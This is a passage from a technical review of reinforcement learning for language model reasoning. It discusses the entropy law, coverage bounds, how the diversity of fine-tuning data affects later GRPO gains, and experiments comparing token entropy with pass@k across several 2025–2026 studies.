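Cui and colleagues also used the curve to make forecasts for the Qwen2.5 models. They fitted it to the first 36 training steps and predicted the next 200, with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in math and 1.2 in programming. For Qwen2.5-7B, the same curve fitted runs with three reinforcement learning algorithms, but changing the training data changed the constants. Across the Qwen2.5 family, both constants varied smoothly with model size.

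### Why entropy falls

The explanation by Cui and colleagues starts from the scores z that determine the probability of each option. To a first approximation, a small change Δz in the scores changes entropy by

$$\Delta H\approx-\sum_i p_i(\log p_i+H)\,\Delta z_i=-\text{Cov}(\log p,\Delta z).$$

The two expressions are equal because the average of log p is −H. In the simplest policy gradient training, each score changes by $\eta\,p_iA_i$, where η is the step size and $A_i$ is the option's advantage. Entropy therefore falls when already likely options get more reward, and rises when unlikely options do.

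Suppose a model gives "add" a probability of 80% and "multiply" 20%. If adding is correct, training lowers the entropy from the start. If multiplying is correct, entropy first rises from 0.50 to 0.69, when the two options are equally likely, and then falls as "multiply" becomes more likely. A steady fall in entropy suggests that training mostly reinforces choices the model already preferred. In a run with Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive throughout and was larger on problems that the model solved more often.

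Later tests of the formula on real training runs gave conflicting results. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports only weak correlations between the covariance and the change in entropy. It suggests this is because the derivation assumes plain gradient descent, which is not the optimiser used in practice. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports much better agreement. Across 44 intervals between saved versions of models in 11 runs, the covariance correctly predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42, with a median error of 12.7% in the size of the change. Measurements fluctuate a lot from one training step to the next, which may explain some of the disagreement.

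### Does more starting entropy mean a higher limit?

The entropy law does not imply that a model that starts with more entropy can reach a higher accuracy, though people often read it that way. Suppose that a = 0.25 and b = 0.75 for two models. One starts with an entropy of 0.8 and an accuracy of 19%, the other with an entropy of 0.4 and an accuracy of 38%. Both approach the same limit, 50%. The model with more entropy gains 31 points instead of 12, but only because it started lower.

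The limit depends on a and b. A third model with the same a but b = 0.9 would approach 65%, even if its starting entropy were also 0.4. For models with the same constants, the law links starting entropy to the gain from training, but starting entropy alone does not determine final accuracy. Raising a model's entropy without changing its constants would lower its accuracy by moving it back along the same curve. A higher limit requires a different curve, and Cui and colleagues report that some changes to the algorithm lead to both higher entropy and higher final accuracy.

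The fit does not show that falling entropy causes the gains either. In these runs, both quantities change quickly at first and then level off, so a curve with two adjustable constants could fit them well even if neither affected the other. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives the same form as an approximation, but only under conditions including a perfect average reward for the ideal trained model and a particular schedule of step sizes. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that other models and training data have produced different patterns, so the law may not be universal. They also attribute the ceiling to the loss of entropy, not to an intrinsic limit of reinforcement learning.

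Very low entropy also stops learning for a more direct reason. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Shen that, without entropy control, the size of the policy gradient is at most twice the policy's entropy. A model with almost no entropy can therefore hardly change. But this is only an upper limit, so high entropy doesn't guarantee learning. A model that produces many different answers, all of them wrong, has high entropy and still gets no update from the reward.

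### What coverage makes possible, and at what cost

GRPO samples answers from the current model and relies on some of them succeeding. A better search method might depend less on what the starting model produces. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) examines how far any algorithm could reduce that dependence. It counts the answers that the algorithm submits for a reward separately from those it has to sample.

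They measure coverage by the largest factor by which the optimum under a KL penalty raises the probability of any answer:

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

A low value means good coverage. If the reward is pass-or-fail and the penalty is weak, a problem that the starting model solves with probability p contributes about 1/p, as in the theory of best-of-n. The penalty also caps the value at $e^{1/\beta}$, because the optimal policy never raises an answer's probability by more than that factor.

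Poor coverage does not have to increase the number of rewards needed for learning. An algorithm that only samples from its current model can need about $C_{\text{cov}}$ rewards or more, up to the cap. But an earlier algorithm, XPO, adds a bonus for exploring unfamiliar answers, and the number of rewards it needs depends on d, the number of features, rather than on coverage. Features are the numerical properties by which the model distinguishes answers. However, nobody knows how to carry out XPO's updates efficiently.

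Foster and colleagues prove that some computation of this kind is unavoidable. When d is large enough, there are cases in which an algorithm must either submit a sizeable fraction of all possible answers for a reward or draw on the order of $\min(C_{\text{cov}}, e^{1/(2\beta)})$ samples. In the cases used in the proof, only one of many answers earns a reward, and the algorithm has to find it. It can guess blindly at model settings that would make that answer likely, which takes exponentially many tries as d grows, or sample from the starting model until the answer turns up. The bound holds even if the algorithm can sample from any version of the model that training could produce.

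The amount of sampling matters especially in RLVR. If people have to judge each answer, needing fewer judgments may justify a great deal of extra sampling. When a program grades the answers, grading usually takes little compute and sampling often takes the most, so an algorithm that reduces only the grading offers less. However, the proof uses a single prompt, which leaves no easier problems to practise on first. It shows only that poor coverage can make learning require a prohibitive amount of sampling.

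With good coverage, both costs can be manageable. Foster and colleagues propose an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that works in two phases:

1. It samples many pairs of answers from the starting model, but requests rewards only for pairs whose features differ enough from those it has already kept. More sampling can improve this collection without requiring many more rewards.
2. It fits a reward estimate to the results, uses the estimate to choose among further samples from the starting model, and updates it with their rewards. It ignores the estimate for answers whose features the collection does not cover well.

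The amount of sampling the algorithm needs grows in proportion to $C_{\text{cov}}$, but the number of rewards it needs does not, apart from logarithmic factors. The extra sampling continues after training, because producing each answer can take about $C_{\text{cov}}$ samples from the starting model. This sampling has an advantage, because Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm that explores only with ordinary models from the class it is training can be efficient in both rewards and computation, even with good coverage.

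These results are for a simplified model in which the features are fixed and training changes only their weights, much like retraining only the last layer of a network.

Exploring step by step can greatly reduce the computation needed. If a solution requires 20 correct choices in a row, and the starting model makes each one half the time, it produces the whole solution about once in a million attempts. Its coverage of complete answers is therefore very poor, but at each step the probability of the correct choice only needs to double. Foster and colleagues prove that the computation needed by an algorithm that explores at each step can depend on this much smaller factor, provided that the optimal model can generate answers token by token and its choices depend on the features in a suitably simple way.

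## Do more diverse starting models end up better after reinforcement learning?

More diverse starting models usually end up better, but few experiments separate diversity from the other things that make a good starting model. Two fine-tuned models with the same accuracy can improve by very different amounts under the same reinforcement learning, and the one that solves more problems at least once in many attempts tends to perform better afterward. Models fine-tuned on more varied worked solutions also tend to perform better after reinforcement learning. Most of these studies compare models' final performance rather than how much they improved.

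### Predicting the result before training

Developers often start reinforcement learning from the fine-tuned model with the highest accuracy. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is a good rule in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*. They trained hundreds of models with SFT and then GRPO, starting from Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct and the base model Qwen3-4B. They used more than a million GPU-hours and measured accuracy on seven math benchmarks.

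In one set of experiments, they varied the number of SFT examples and epochs but not the dataset. In the other, they fixed SFT at one epoch and varied which examples they used, choosing the shortest solutions, the longest, a random sample or a mixture. They ran reinforcement learning at least four times for each recipe and reported the best result. The table shows how well three measurements taken before reinforcement learning ranked the models by final accuracy. A rank correlation of 1 means the order was exactly right, and 0 means there was no relationship.

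| What varied | Model | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Loss on held-out solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of SFT | Llama | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| | Mistral | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Choice of examples | Llama | 0.69 | 0.94 | not comparable |
| | Mistral | 0.70 | 0.98 | not comparable |

Pass@64 was the better predictor in all four cases, but each correlation was computed from only 10 to 17 fine-tuned models. With ten models, a rank correlation of 0.78 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.95. Final scores were also harder to predict than the models' ranking. Kang and colleagues fitted a line to half of the models and used it to predict the final accuracy of the rest. For the Mistral models that differed in the amount of SFT, pass@64 explained 57% of the variation in final accuracy on average, compared with 29% for pass@1 and 79% for held-out loss.

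Accuracy after SFT was most misleading when the SFT data were repetitive or easy. Training on the same examples for eight epochs instead of two raised accuracy after SFT but led to visibly worse results after reinforcement learning. Training on the shortest solutions also raised accuracy quickly but left the model with less to gain from reinforcement learning. But two epochs on half the examples usually beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning, so some repetition helped, and having more distinct examples was not better in itself.

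Qwen3 was an exception. More SFT examples greatly raised its accuracy before reinforcement learning but hardly changed its final accuracy, and repeating the examples for more epochs made the final result worse. Selecting the longest solutions for SFT did help, as did selecting an equal mixture of the longest and shortest, which gave the best final result of any Qwen3 model in the study. Kang and colleagues left Qwen3 out of the correlations, which therefore describe only the two models whose final accuracy clearly depended on SFT.

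Pass@64 also reflects how many problems a model can solve at all, so these correlations are not yet evidence about diversity. Suppose one model can solve 60% of the problems and another can solve 80%, and each attempt at a solvable problem has a 50% chance of success. Their pass@1 is 30% and 40%, and their pass@64 is 60% and 80%. The second model would probably finish ahead after reinforcement learning, even though its answers to the problems it can solve are no more varied than the first model's.

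Pass@64 may predict the outcome well simply because it counts most of the problems that a model solves at least a few times in a hundred, including those that GRPO can learn from. The held-out loss suggests a broader explanation too, because it ranked the models almost as well without any sampling. It measures how little probability a model assigns to worked solutions it has not seen. A high loss could mean that the model has become narrow or that it has overfitted in other ways.

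### Choosing varied solutions for SFT

A causal test needs to change the starting model's diversity directly. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) did this through the SFT data in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*. They selected a set of varied solutions and a set of similar ones from the same pool, trained a copy of the same model on each set, and then gave both copies the same reinforcement learning.

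To compare solutions, they use a program that gives each one a *fingerprint* describing its route, meaning its sequence of reasoning steps:

1. The program splits the reasoning into steps and uses fixed rules to label each one, for example as a calculation, a check or an enumeration. The version for puzzles has 18 labels.
2. It arranges the steps in a tree. An ordinary step continues the current branch, an exploratory step opens a new one, and backtracking returns to an earlier point.
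3. It converts the labels and the tree into a list of numbers, such as how often each kind of step occurs and which kinds follow one another. The puzzle version has 1,373 numbers.
4. It puts the numbers on comparable scales, so that the distance between two lists indicates how much the routes differ.

For the diverse set, Zhang and colleagues cluster the fingerprints and choose solutions from each cluster in proportion to its size. Within a cluster, they repeatedly add the solution farthest from those already chosen. For the similar set, they take the solutions closest to the pool's average.

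The main experiment used RLVE, a collection of puzzle generators with adjustable difficulty and automatic checkers. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo3-7B on 50,000 correct solutions of each kind, drawn from 64 types of puzzle, and then trained both versions with GRPO on 384 types. On the 321 test types absent from SFT, the diverse version's pass@8 was 16.9 percentage points higher. It also did better on puzzles harder than any in either stage of training.

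The diverse version solved 1,133 test questions that the similar version missed, and missed only 53 that the similar version solved. Together with the reported overlap, these figures imply that the diverse version solved about 2,300 questions in total and the similar version about 1,220. The diverse version solved nearly every question the similar one did and almost as many more, so the two had not merely become good at different puzzles.

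The gap is large partly because the similar set was deliberately narrow, so the experiment does not show how much a developer would gain over an ordinary selection. Zhang and colleagues measured that gain on three public collections of reasoning data, where their selection beat random selection and several other methods, with relative improvements in average score of 1.2% to 10.8%. All of their results after reinforcement learning come from one training run per condition, so chance differences between runs could explain the smaller improvements, though probably not the gap of 1,133 questions to 53.

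### What else the selection changed

The diverse puzzle set may also have covered a wider range of problems. The researchers selected solutions from the whole pool without a quota for each type of puzzle, so solutions close to the average could come disproportionately from a few types. In a comparable experiment with Qwen3-4B, both sets had 50,000 solutions, but the similar set contained at least two solutions to 10,482 problems, compared with 5,910 for the diverse set. This suggests that the similar set covered fewer problems.

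Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, gives a better-controlled test because every problem is of the same type. Zhang and colleagues chose 86,792 diverse solutions and 86,792 similar ones from one pool. After the same reinforcement learning, the model first trained on the diverse set solved 53.6% of new boards at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 31.4% for the model first trained on the similar set. The boards in the two sets could still differ in difficulty.

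The researchers matched the number of solutions but not their length. This may matter because models in Kang and colleagues' experiments did much worse after SFT on short solutions. The fingerprints include the lengths of steps, so selecting by fingerprint can change the amount of text as well as its variety.

It is also unclear how far the fingerprints capture different methods. For Qwen3-4B, the diverse and similar sets contained almost the same number of reasoning patterns per problem (32 and 31), and the patterns were about as evenly spread in both. The sets differed in how the solutions combined those patterns, and the average distance between solutions was 2.3 times as large in the diverse set. Zhang and colleagues caution that this does not count distinct algorithms. Two solutions could use the same mathematical idea but check and backtrack at different points.

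Varied solutions often come from several teacher models, which could differ in quality as well as in how they solve problems. In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B went through SFT on 12 solutions per puzzle and then reinforcement learning. Its pass@64 was 35.2% when the solutions came from 12 teachers, 28.0% when they came from one, and 12.8% without SFT. Unlike the Olmo 3 comparison, this experiment varied the number of teachers directly, but it also changed which models were the teachers. More teachers were not always better. In a separate set of experiments, average pass@64 on math benchmarks was 59.0% with two teachers and 55.3% with five.

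Zhang and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using a single teacher, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, to write every solution. From these they selected diverse and similar sets of 10,000, 25,000 and 50,000 solutions. They gave each subject area an equal share and allowed at most eight solutions per problem, which also limits differences in coverage. After reinforcement learning, the versions of Qwen3-4B trained on diverse sets had an average pass@8 on ten math competitions 3.4 to 6.2 points higher than those trained on similar sets. The effect is much smaller than in the puzzle experiment, but it is better evidence that the routes themselves matter.

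### Did variety create more mixed groups?

If variety helps GRPO by creating more mixed groups, a more diverse model should produce more of them before reinforcement learning begins. Zhang and colleagues checked this in another pair of OLMo3-7B models, each fine-tuned on 100,000 solutions. They drew eight attempts at each of 64 math problems. The diverse version had mixed results on 54.7% of the problems and the similar version on 46.9%, although the diverse version was slightly less accurate on average. Before fine-tuning, the share of problems with mixed results was 51.6%.

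The explanation predicts this pattern, but the difference between the two versions is 35 problems against 30 out of 64, and a different sample could easily have erased it. The main puzzle experiment supports the explanation too, since the diverse version there also had more mixed groups and fewer complete failures before reinforcement learning.

Neither measurement shows that the additional mixed groups caused the better final results. The researchers also note that a higher final score does not by itself mean that a model improved more during reinforcement learning. If the diverse version already had a higher pass@8 after SFT, some of the final gap could have existed before reinforcement learning began.

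### Equal accuracy before, unequal gains after

An experiment with a different SFT loss comes closer to isolating the gain. Ordinary SFT weights every token of an example answer equally. An existing method, DFT, weights each token by the probability the model currently gives it. Training therefore makes likely tokens even more likely, which increases their weight further, while the model hardly learns the unlikely ones.

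Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026), in *PriFT*, avoid this feedback by calculating the weights from a frozen copy of the model before SFT. In their PriFT-prob version, the loss is

$$-\sum_t \pi_{\text{frozen}}(y_t)\,\log \pi(y_t),$$

where $y_t$ is the example's token at position t and both probabilities depend on the preceding text. DFT has the same form but takes the weight from the model in training. A second version, PriFT-mass, uses only tokens that rank high enough in the frozen model's distribution and weights them equally. A token qualifies if it and all tokens no likelier than it together have at least half of the probability. In an 80-to-20 split, the likelier token qualifies and the other does not.

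The researchers trained two models with each method and then applied the same reinforcement learning to them. The table shows average results (%) on five math benchmarks before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model | SFT method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Ordinary | 17.8 → 32.2 | 50.3 → 61.6 |
| | DFT | 31.4 → 35.2 | 54.2 → 59.1 |
| | PriFT-prob | 31.4 → 38.6 | 63.7 → 66.0 |
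| | PriFT-mass | 32.7 → 39.0 | 64.5 → 67.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 23.2 → 42.7 | 55.0 → 70.2 |
| | DFT | 36.4 → 39.6 | 57.4 → 59.4 |
| | PriFT-prob | 36.7 → 46.2 | 63.8 → 70.2 |
| | PriFT-mass | 39.2 → 47.7 | 65.6 → 67.6 |

A model that is more accurate after SFT can end up less accurate after reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B trained with DFT was 13 points more accurate than with ordinary SFT before reinforcement learning, but 3 points less accurate afterwards. On the smaller model, DFT stayed ahead but lost most of its lead.

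The comparison between DFT and PriFT-prob is more informative because the two had almost the same accuracy before reinforcement learning. PriFT-prob's pass@16 was 9 points higher on the smaller model and 6 points higher on the larger one, and its accuracy rose two to three times as much during reinforcement learning. Starting accuracy cannot explain the larger gain, so this is good evidence that reinforcement learning benefits from problems the model solves only occasionally.

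This comparison does not show that variety alone made the difference. DFT left many more tokens with almost no uncertainty, but it also moved the model much farther from where it started. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues measured that distance in Llama-2-7B after training it on medical questions, and both PriFT versions stayed far closer to the original. A model that has moved less may have kept other abilities that help it learn, as well as a wider range of answers.

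Pass@16 before reinforcement learning also doesn't fully predict the results afterward. On Qwen3-8B, ordinary SFT had the lowest pass@16 before reinforcement learning but gained the most accuracy, partly because it started so low. It finished above DFT on both measures.

### Making SFT less confident

Chen, Liu and Meng (2026), in *SED-SFT*, changed diversity while keeping accuracy after SFT close to that of ordinary training. They add a penalty to the usual loss, so that a token with probability p contributes

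$$-\log p+\left(p-\tfrac12\right)^2.$$

The penalty is smallest at 50%. It mostly cancels the push towards certainty, but does not pull a confident model back to 50%. At p = 90%, the combined loss pushes the probability up with 28% of the strength of the usual loss, and at 99% with only 3%. The researchers apply the penalty only where the model's two or three most likely tokens leave enough probability for alternatives, which is about 30% of positions in their main setting. This restriction spares tokens such as the next digit of a calculation.

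They compared this method with ordinary SFT, DFT and GEM, the loss by Li and colleagues that protects less likely tokens. They measured diversity with Self-BLEU, which scores how much a model's answers overlap in wording, so a lower score means more diversity. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with accuracy averaged over eight math benchmarks.

| SFT method | Self-BLEU | Accuracy before RL | Accuracy after RL |
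|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.1 | 22.3% | 35.7% |
| DFT | 51.3 | 25.4% | 31.0% |
| GEM | 38.5 | 20.6% | 32.7% |
| SED-SFT | 35.6 | 22.0% | 37.7% |

SED-SFT scored 0.2 points below ordinary SFT before reinforcement learning and 2.1 points above it afterward. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, it went from 1.0 point below to 1.2 above. Higher starting accuracy cannot explain these improvements, although Chen, Liu and Meng did not measure how far each model had moved from its starting point.

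Added variety does not always help. GEM's answers were more varied in wording than those from ordinary SFT, but they were less accurate both before and after reinforcement learning and improved slightly less during it.

SED-SFT's advantage also depended on its settings. The researchers tried six settings on the Llama model, and the 37.7% in the table is the best result. Two of the others scored below ordinary SFT, and two scored less than 0.1 points above it. If the researchers chose the setting by its benchmark results, the reported improvement is probably too high.

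### When accuracy rises too

*Learning While Staying Curious* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) had more success with a similar aim, but its method, CurioSFT, also improved accuracy before reinforcement learning. CurioSFT is a form of *self-distillation*, in which a model learns partly from its own predictions. During SFT, the model is trained to imitate the example answers and also to match the predictions of a slowly updated copy of itself at a higher temperature. The higher temperature keeps the tokens in the same order of likelihood, so the method adds little probability to tokens to which the model already gives very low probability. CurioSFT raises the temperature most where the model is already uncertain.

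The researchers trained the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five SFT methods, then trained each resulting model with GRPO. One of the SFT methods, PSFT, limits how much training can change the model. The table gives token entropy after SFT and average accuracy on six math benchmarks.

| SFT method | Token entropy | Accuracy before RL | Accuracy after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.31 | 48.5% | 53.7% |
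| DFT | 0.29 | 48.4% | 54.4% |
| GEM | 0.66 | 49.3% | 56.2% |
| PSFT | 0.32 | 50.3% | 56.8% |
| CurioSFT | 0.43 | 51.0% | 58.7% |

CurioSFT finished 5.0 points above ordinary SFT, but it was already 2.5 points ahead when reinforcement learning began, so only half of its final advantage came from a larger gain during reinforcement learning. CurioSFT also gained more than ordinary SFT with Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but by smaller margins of 0.7 and 1.5 points.

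In this experiment, accuracy before reinforcement learning predicted performance afterward better than entropy did. Ranking the five methods by their initial accuracy gives almost their final order, with only DFT and ordinary SFT swapped. GEM had by far the highest entropy but finished third, behind PSFT, whose entropy was less than half as high. This only partly conflicts with the results of Kang and colleagues, since none of these methods involved the extreme repetition or easy examples that made accuracy misleading there.

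After reinforcement learning, GEM beat ordinary SFT by 2.5 points here but lost to it by 3.0 points in the experiments by Chen, Liu and Meng. The two studies used different starting models and SFT data, so a ranking of SFT methods from one study may not hold in another.

Reinforcement learning straight from the base model reached 47.3%, less than ordinary SFT achieved without any reinforcement learning, so the results do not imply that developers should skip SFT to protect diversity. Ordinary SFT also raised token entropy, which was 0.15 in the base model and about twice that afterward.

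### Rearranging the steps

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter*, kept the SFT loss unchanged and created varied solutions with a method called EquivAug. It converts a worked solution to symbols, rearranges it with rules that preserve its meaning, and turns the result back into ordinary language. In arithmetic, it might replace a(b + c) with ab + ac. In logic, it rewrites or reorders the premises so that an automated theorem prover finds a different proof. A symbolic solver checks each version before EquivAug converts it back.

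Liu, Chen and colleagues tested models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K and on FOLIO, a set of logic problems. They compared EquivAug with methods that reword a solution or sample new ones from a model, and followed each with the same GRPO training. EquivAug produced the most varied reasoning after SFT and the highest accuracy after reinforcement learning. They conclude that the benefit comes from variety in the steps, not in the wording.

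This supports a distinction that measures such as Self-BLEU do not capture, but the comparison changes more than the variety of steps. Solutions sampled from a model can reach the right answer through a faulty step, whereas the solver removes such errors from EquivAug's solutions, so some of the benefit could come from more reliable examples. The models may also differ in accuracy after SFT, which could affect the final result even though the later training is the same. Finally, many of the changes are small. For example, expanding a bracket alters the steps but would not count as a new approach under the definition Lee and colleagues gave their annotators.

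### Could lost plasticity explain the results?

Models that have had too much SFT may learn less from reinforcement learning because they have lost *plasticity*, the ability to change with further training. On this view, an over-trained model could get plenty of mixed groups and still learn slowly from them. The over-training would cause both its narrow answers and its small gain, without one causing the other. Zhang and colleagues cite *When RL Fails after SFT: Rejuvenating Model Plasticity for Robust SFT-to-RL Handoff* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) among several papers that caution against too much SFT.

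The prediction study by Kang and colleagues fits this explanation well. Training for more epochs eventually made models worse at learning from reinforcement learning. Loss on held-out solutions, a standard sign of overfitting, predicted the ranking of final results almost as well as pass@64 did. In one math benchmark comparison, models trained on fewer examples repeated more often, with a higher learning rate, or both, did better after SFT but improved less during reinforcement learning. All of these changes could reduce both plasticity and diversity.

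The route-selection experiments are harder to explain this way, because both versions in each comparison had the same number of examples and the same training recipe, so neither had more SFT. Plasticity could still play a part, since a model may overfit sooner when its examples resemble one another. But then the lack of variety in the data would have caused the loss of plasticity. The SED-SFT results also show a larger gain after the same amount of SFT.

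DFT's small gains fit both explanations, because DFT narrowed the model's answers and also moved the model far from its starting point. Dang and colleagues tried weight averaging before reinforcement learning, which is ambiguous in the same way. Averaging with an early version of the model restores some variety, but it also undoes part of what later SFT did to the weights.

The two explanations also overlap. When a model is nearly certain of every token, its answers are alike and the policy gradient is tiny, so low entropy can be both a loss of diversity and a loss of plasticity. The explanations differ most clearly when a narrow model gets enough mixed groups. Its gains should catch up with those of a more varied model if a shortage of mixed groups was the problem, but it should remain behind if it has lost plasticity. An experiment suggested by Zhang and colleagues could test this by filtering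 or reweighting the groups so that the diverse and similar versions learn from the same number of problems with mixed results.

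## Is higher entropy the kind of diversity that helps?

Token entropy is the easiest kind of diversity to track during training because it requires no grading or comparison of answers, so many researchers use it to judge how well a model explores. But entropy rises whenever probability spreads out, even if correct answers become no more likely, in which case pass@k does not improve. The strongest evidence against the simple claim that diversity helps comes from experiments in which entropy and pass@k do not rise together.

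### Spreading probability over useless tokens

Suppose a solution is 200 tokens long and its first token decides the method. The model has a 20% chance of choosing a method that works and an 80% chance of choosing one that fails, and it picks every later token with probability 1. The table compares this model with two altered versions. The first has a 1% chance at each later token of picking one of 1,000 useless tokens, any of which ruins the solution. The second chooses each method half the time and is otherwise unchanged.

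| Version | Average token entropy | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0025 | 20% | 83% |
| With useless tokens | 0.127 | 2.7% | 20% |
| With both methods equally likely | 0.0035 | 50% | 99.6% |

The useless tokens raise entropy about fiftyfold and ruin most solutions. Balancing the methods makes at least one success in eight attempts almost certain but barely changes entropy, because it affects only one token in 200. The example exaggerates the damage from useless tokens, since real models often recover from an odd token, but small risks do add up over a long solution.

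*The Illusion of Diversity* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) argues that spreading a model's probability over more outputs is more likely to harm than help. Wrong token sequences vastly outnumber correct ones, so training that spreads probability without regard to correctness will mostly spread it over errors.

### Changing entropy from the start of pre-training

In *Diversity or Precision?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a high-entropy base model is a better starting point for reinforcement learning. They pre-trained models on 500 billion tokens with loss functions that raised or lowered entropy, mid-trained them on another 100 billion, and gave them all the same GRPO training in math.

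Their loss functions come from treating next-token prediction as reinforcement learning in which each attempt is one token. The model samples a token and receives a reward only if it matches the next token in the real text. If the model samples the right token with probability p, a reward of 1/p cancels that factor and makes the average update identical to that of ordinary cross-entropy. Wrong tokens get no reward, and their probability falls only because all the probabilities must sum to one.

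Wu, Wang and colleagues change the reward for the right token to

$$r=\left(\frac{1}{p}\right)^{(1-p)^{\beta}}.$$

With β = 0, this is ordinary cross-entropy. At p = 50%, the low-entropy setting (β = −0.25) pushes the right token up 14% more than cross-entropy, and the high-entropy setting (β = 0.5) pushes it up 18% less. The difference is smaller for tokens with a very high or very low predicted probability. All settings ended pre-training with similar perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text.

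Two other settings keep β = 0 and change the reward for wrong tokens. One penalises wrong tokens outside the model's 100 most likely, which targets useless tokens like those in the example. The other gives a small reward to wrong tokens within the top 100, to preserve plausible alternatives.

The table shows accuracy / majority voting / pass@64, in percent, averaged over six math benchmarks after 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The models have 4, 10 and 20 billion parameters, but the two larger ones use only about 0.5 and 1 billion per token, which may be why the 10-billion model scores lowest.

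| Pre-training loss | 4B | 10B | 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 20.5 / 28.3 / 51.0 | 14.4 / 22.4 / 47.5 | 34.8 / 43.7 / 65.6 |
| Low entropy | 21.3 / 28.8 / 50.4 | 16.2 / 22.5 / 50.8 | 36.1 / 43.1 / 67.5 |
| High entropy | 21.4 / 27.9 / 50.1 | 14.5 / 22.5 / 49.6 | 32.4 / 42.2 / 68.0 |
| Penalty for unlikely wrong tokens | 21.3 / 27.8 / 51.2 | 16.5 / 23.8 / 49.9 | 36.0 / 45.5 / 67.6 |
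| Reward for likely wrong tokens | 21.2 / 28.0 / 50.3 | 14.7 / 21.7 / 49.4 | 34.1 / 42.0 / 64.6 |

The low-entropy setting finished 1.7 and 3.7 points more accurate than the high-entropy one on the two larger models, and tied with it on the smallest. Wu, Wang and colleagues report that low entropy was consistently better on all three measures for the 4B and 10B models, but their results support this much better for accuracy than for pass@64. They tested each model every 100 steps, which gives 30 comparisons per measure across the three sizes. The low-entropy model was ahead in 28 for accuracy, 21 for voting and 15 for pass@64.

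The high-entropy versions of the two larger models gained more from voting. At 20 billion parameters, voting added 9.8 points for the high-entropy model and 7.0 for the low-entropy one, but the low-entropy model still scored higher after voting.

The models that began with the most entropy also lost it rapidly early in reinforcement learning, and their answers became much shorter at the same time. The extra entropy was therefore not available for exploration later on. All the models sampled at temperature 1 during this training, so the experiment does not show whether a lower temperature would have suited the high-entropy ones better.

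Coverage may still matter, because the low-entropy base models also had better pass@k. Before reinforcement learning, their average pass@64 in math was 55.0%, 55.5% and 66.8% at the three sizes, against 54.7%, 54.9% and 64.8% for the high-entropy models. In programming they led by 0.7 to 2.2 points. Higher entropy therefore doesn't always mean better coverage, and the models that started with better coverage were generally more accurate after training. Pass@64 doesn't fully explain final accuracy, though, because at the two smaller sizes, the models trained with ordinary cross-entropy started with slightly better math pass@64 than the low- or high-entropy models and finished with the lowest accuracy.

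The results of the changes to wrong tokens fit the worked example. Penalising unlikely wrong tokens led to higher accuracy and pass@64 than ordinary cross-entropy at every size, and also higher than rewarding likely wrong tokens. Some of these differences are well under a point, but removing probability from useless tokens seems to have helped more than adding it to plausible ones.

### Keeping entropy high during reinforcement learning

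Entropy usually falls while accuracy rises during reinforcement learning, as in the entropy law of Cui and colleagues. If accuracy can't rise unless entropy falls, keeping entropy from falling should also keep accuracy from rising. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using the model's entropy before training as a target. Whenever entropy dropped below the target, training added a reward for higher entropy, which grew for as long as entropy stayed too low.

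They also trained one version only on tokens from successful attempts and another only on tokens from failed ones. Reinforcing successes tends to make likely tokens even more likely, while penalising failures moves probability back to other tokens. The table gives the results on five math benchmarks.

| Training | Final entropy | Accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 20.4% | 68.4% |
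| Ordinary GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Entropy kept near its starting value | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Successful attempts only | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| Failed attempts only | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |

Accuracy more than doubled with entropy close to its starting value, so improvement does not require entropy to fall. Training only on successes and training only on failures gave almost the same accuracy, although final entropy differed sixtyfold.

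Pass@64 in math was almost six points higher after training on failures, but on programming and instruction following it averaged 44.3% for the version trained on failures and 52.5% for the one trained on successes. High entropy may have helped the model find correct answers in math while making its answers to other tasks less reliable.

The study's main comparison covers 19 trained versions of the model. Their final accuracy in math ranged only from 42.2% to 45.7%, and the two most accurate had final entropies of 0.19 and 0.02. The six versions that finished with entropy below 0.05 had an average pass@64 of 70.0%, compared with 73.3% for the other 13. Among those 13, pass@64 did not clearly rise with entropy. Near-zero entropy may therefore be a sign of reduced pass@k, but the versions also differed in training method, so the comparison cannot show that low entropy was the cause.

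### Rewarding entropy directly

Fu and colleagues found that adding a plain entropy bonus to GRPO kept entropy higher but barely improved accuracy. They trained the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen and tested them on six math benchmarks. Accuracy rose by only 0.3 points at each size, and pass@32 fell by 0.6 points for the smaller model and 0.3 points for the larger one.

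Too large an entropy bonus can be much worse. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) reports that in reinforcement learning with few training examples, a plain bonus often made entropy rise out of control until the model wrote incoherent text. Methods that held entropy at a moderate level avoided this but still performed much worse than the paper's own method, which copies how entropy changes during more general training.

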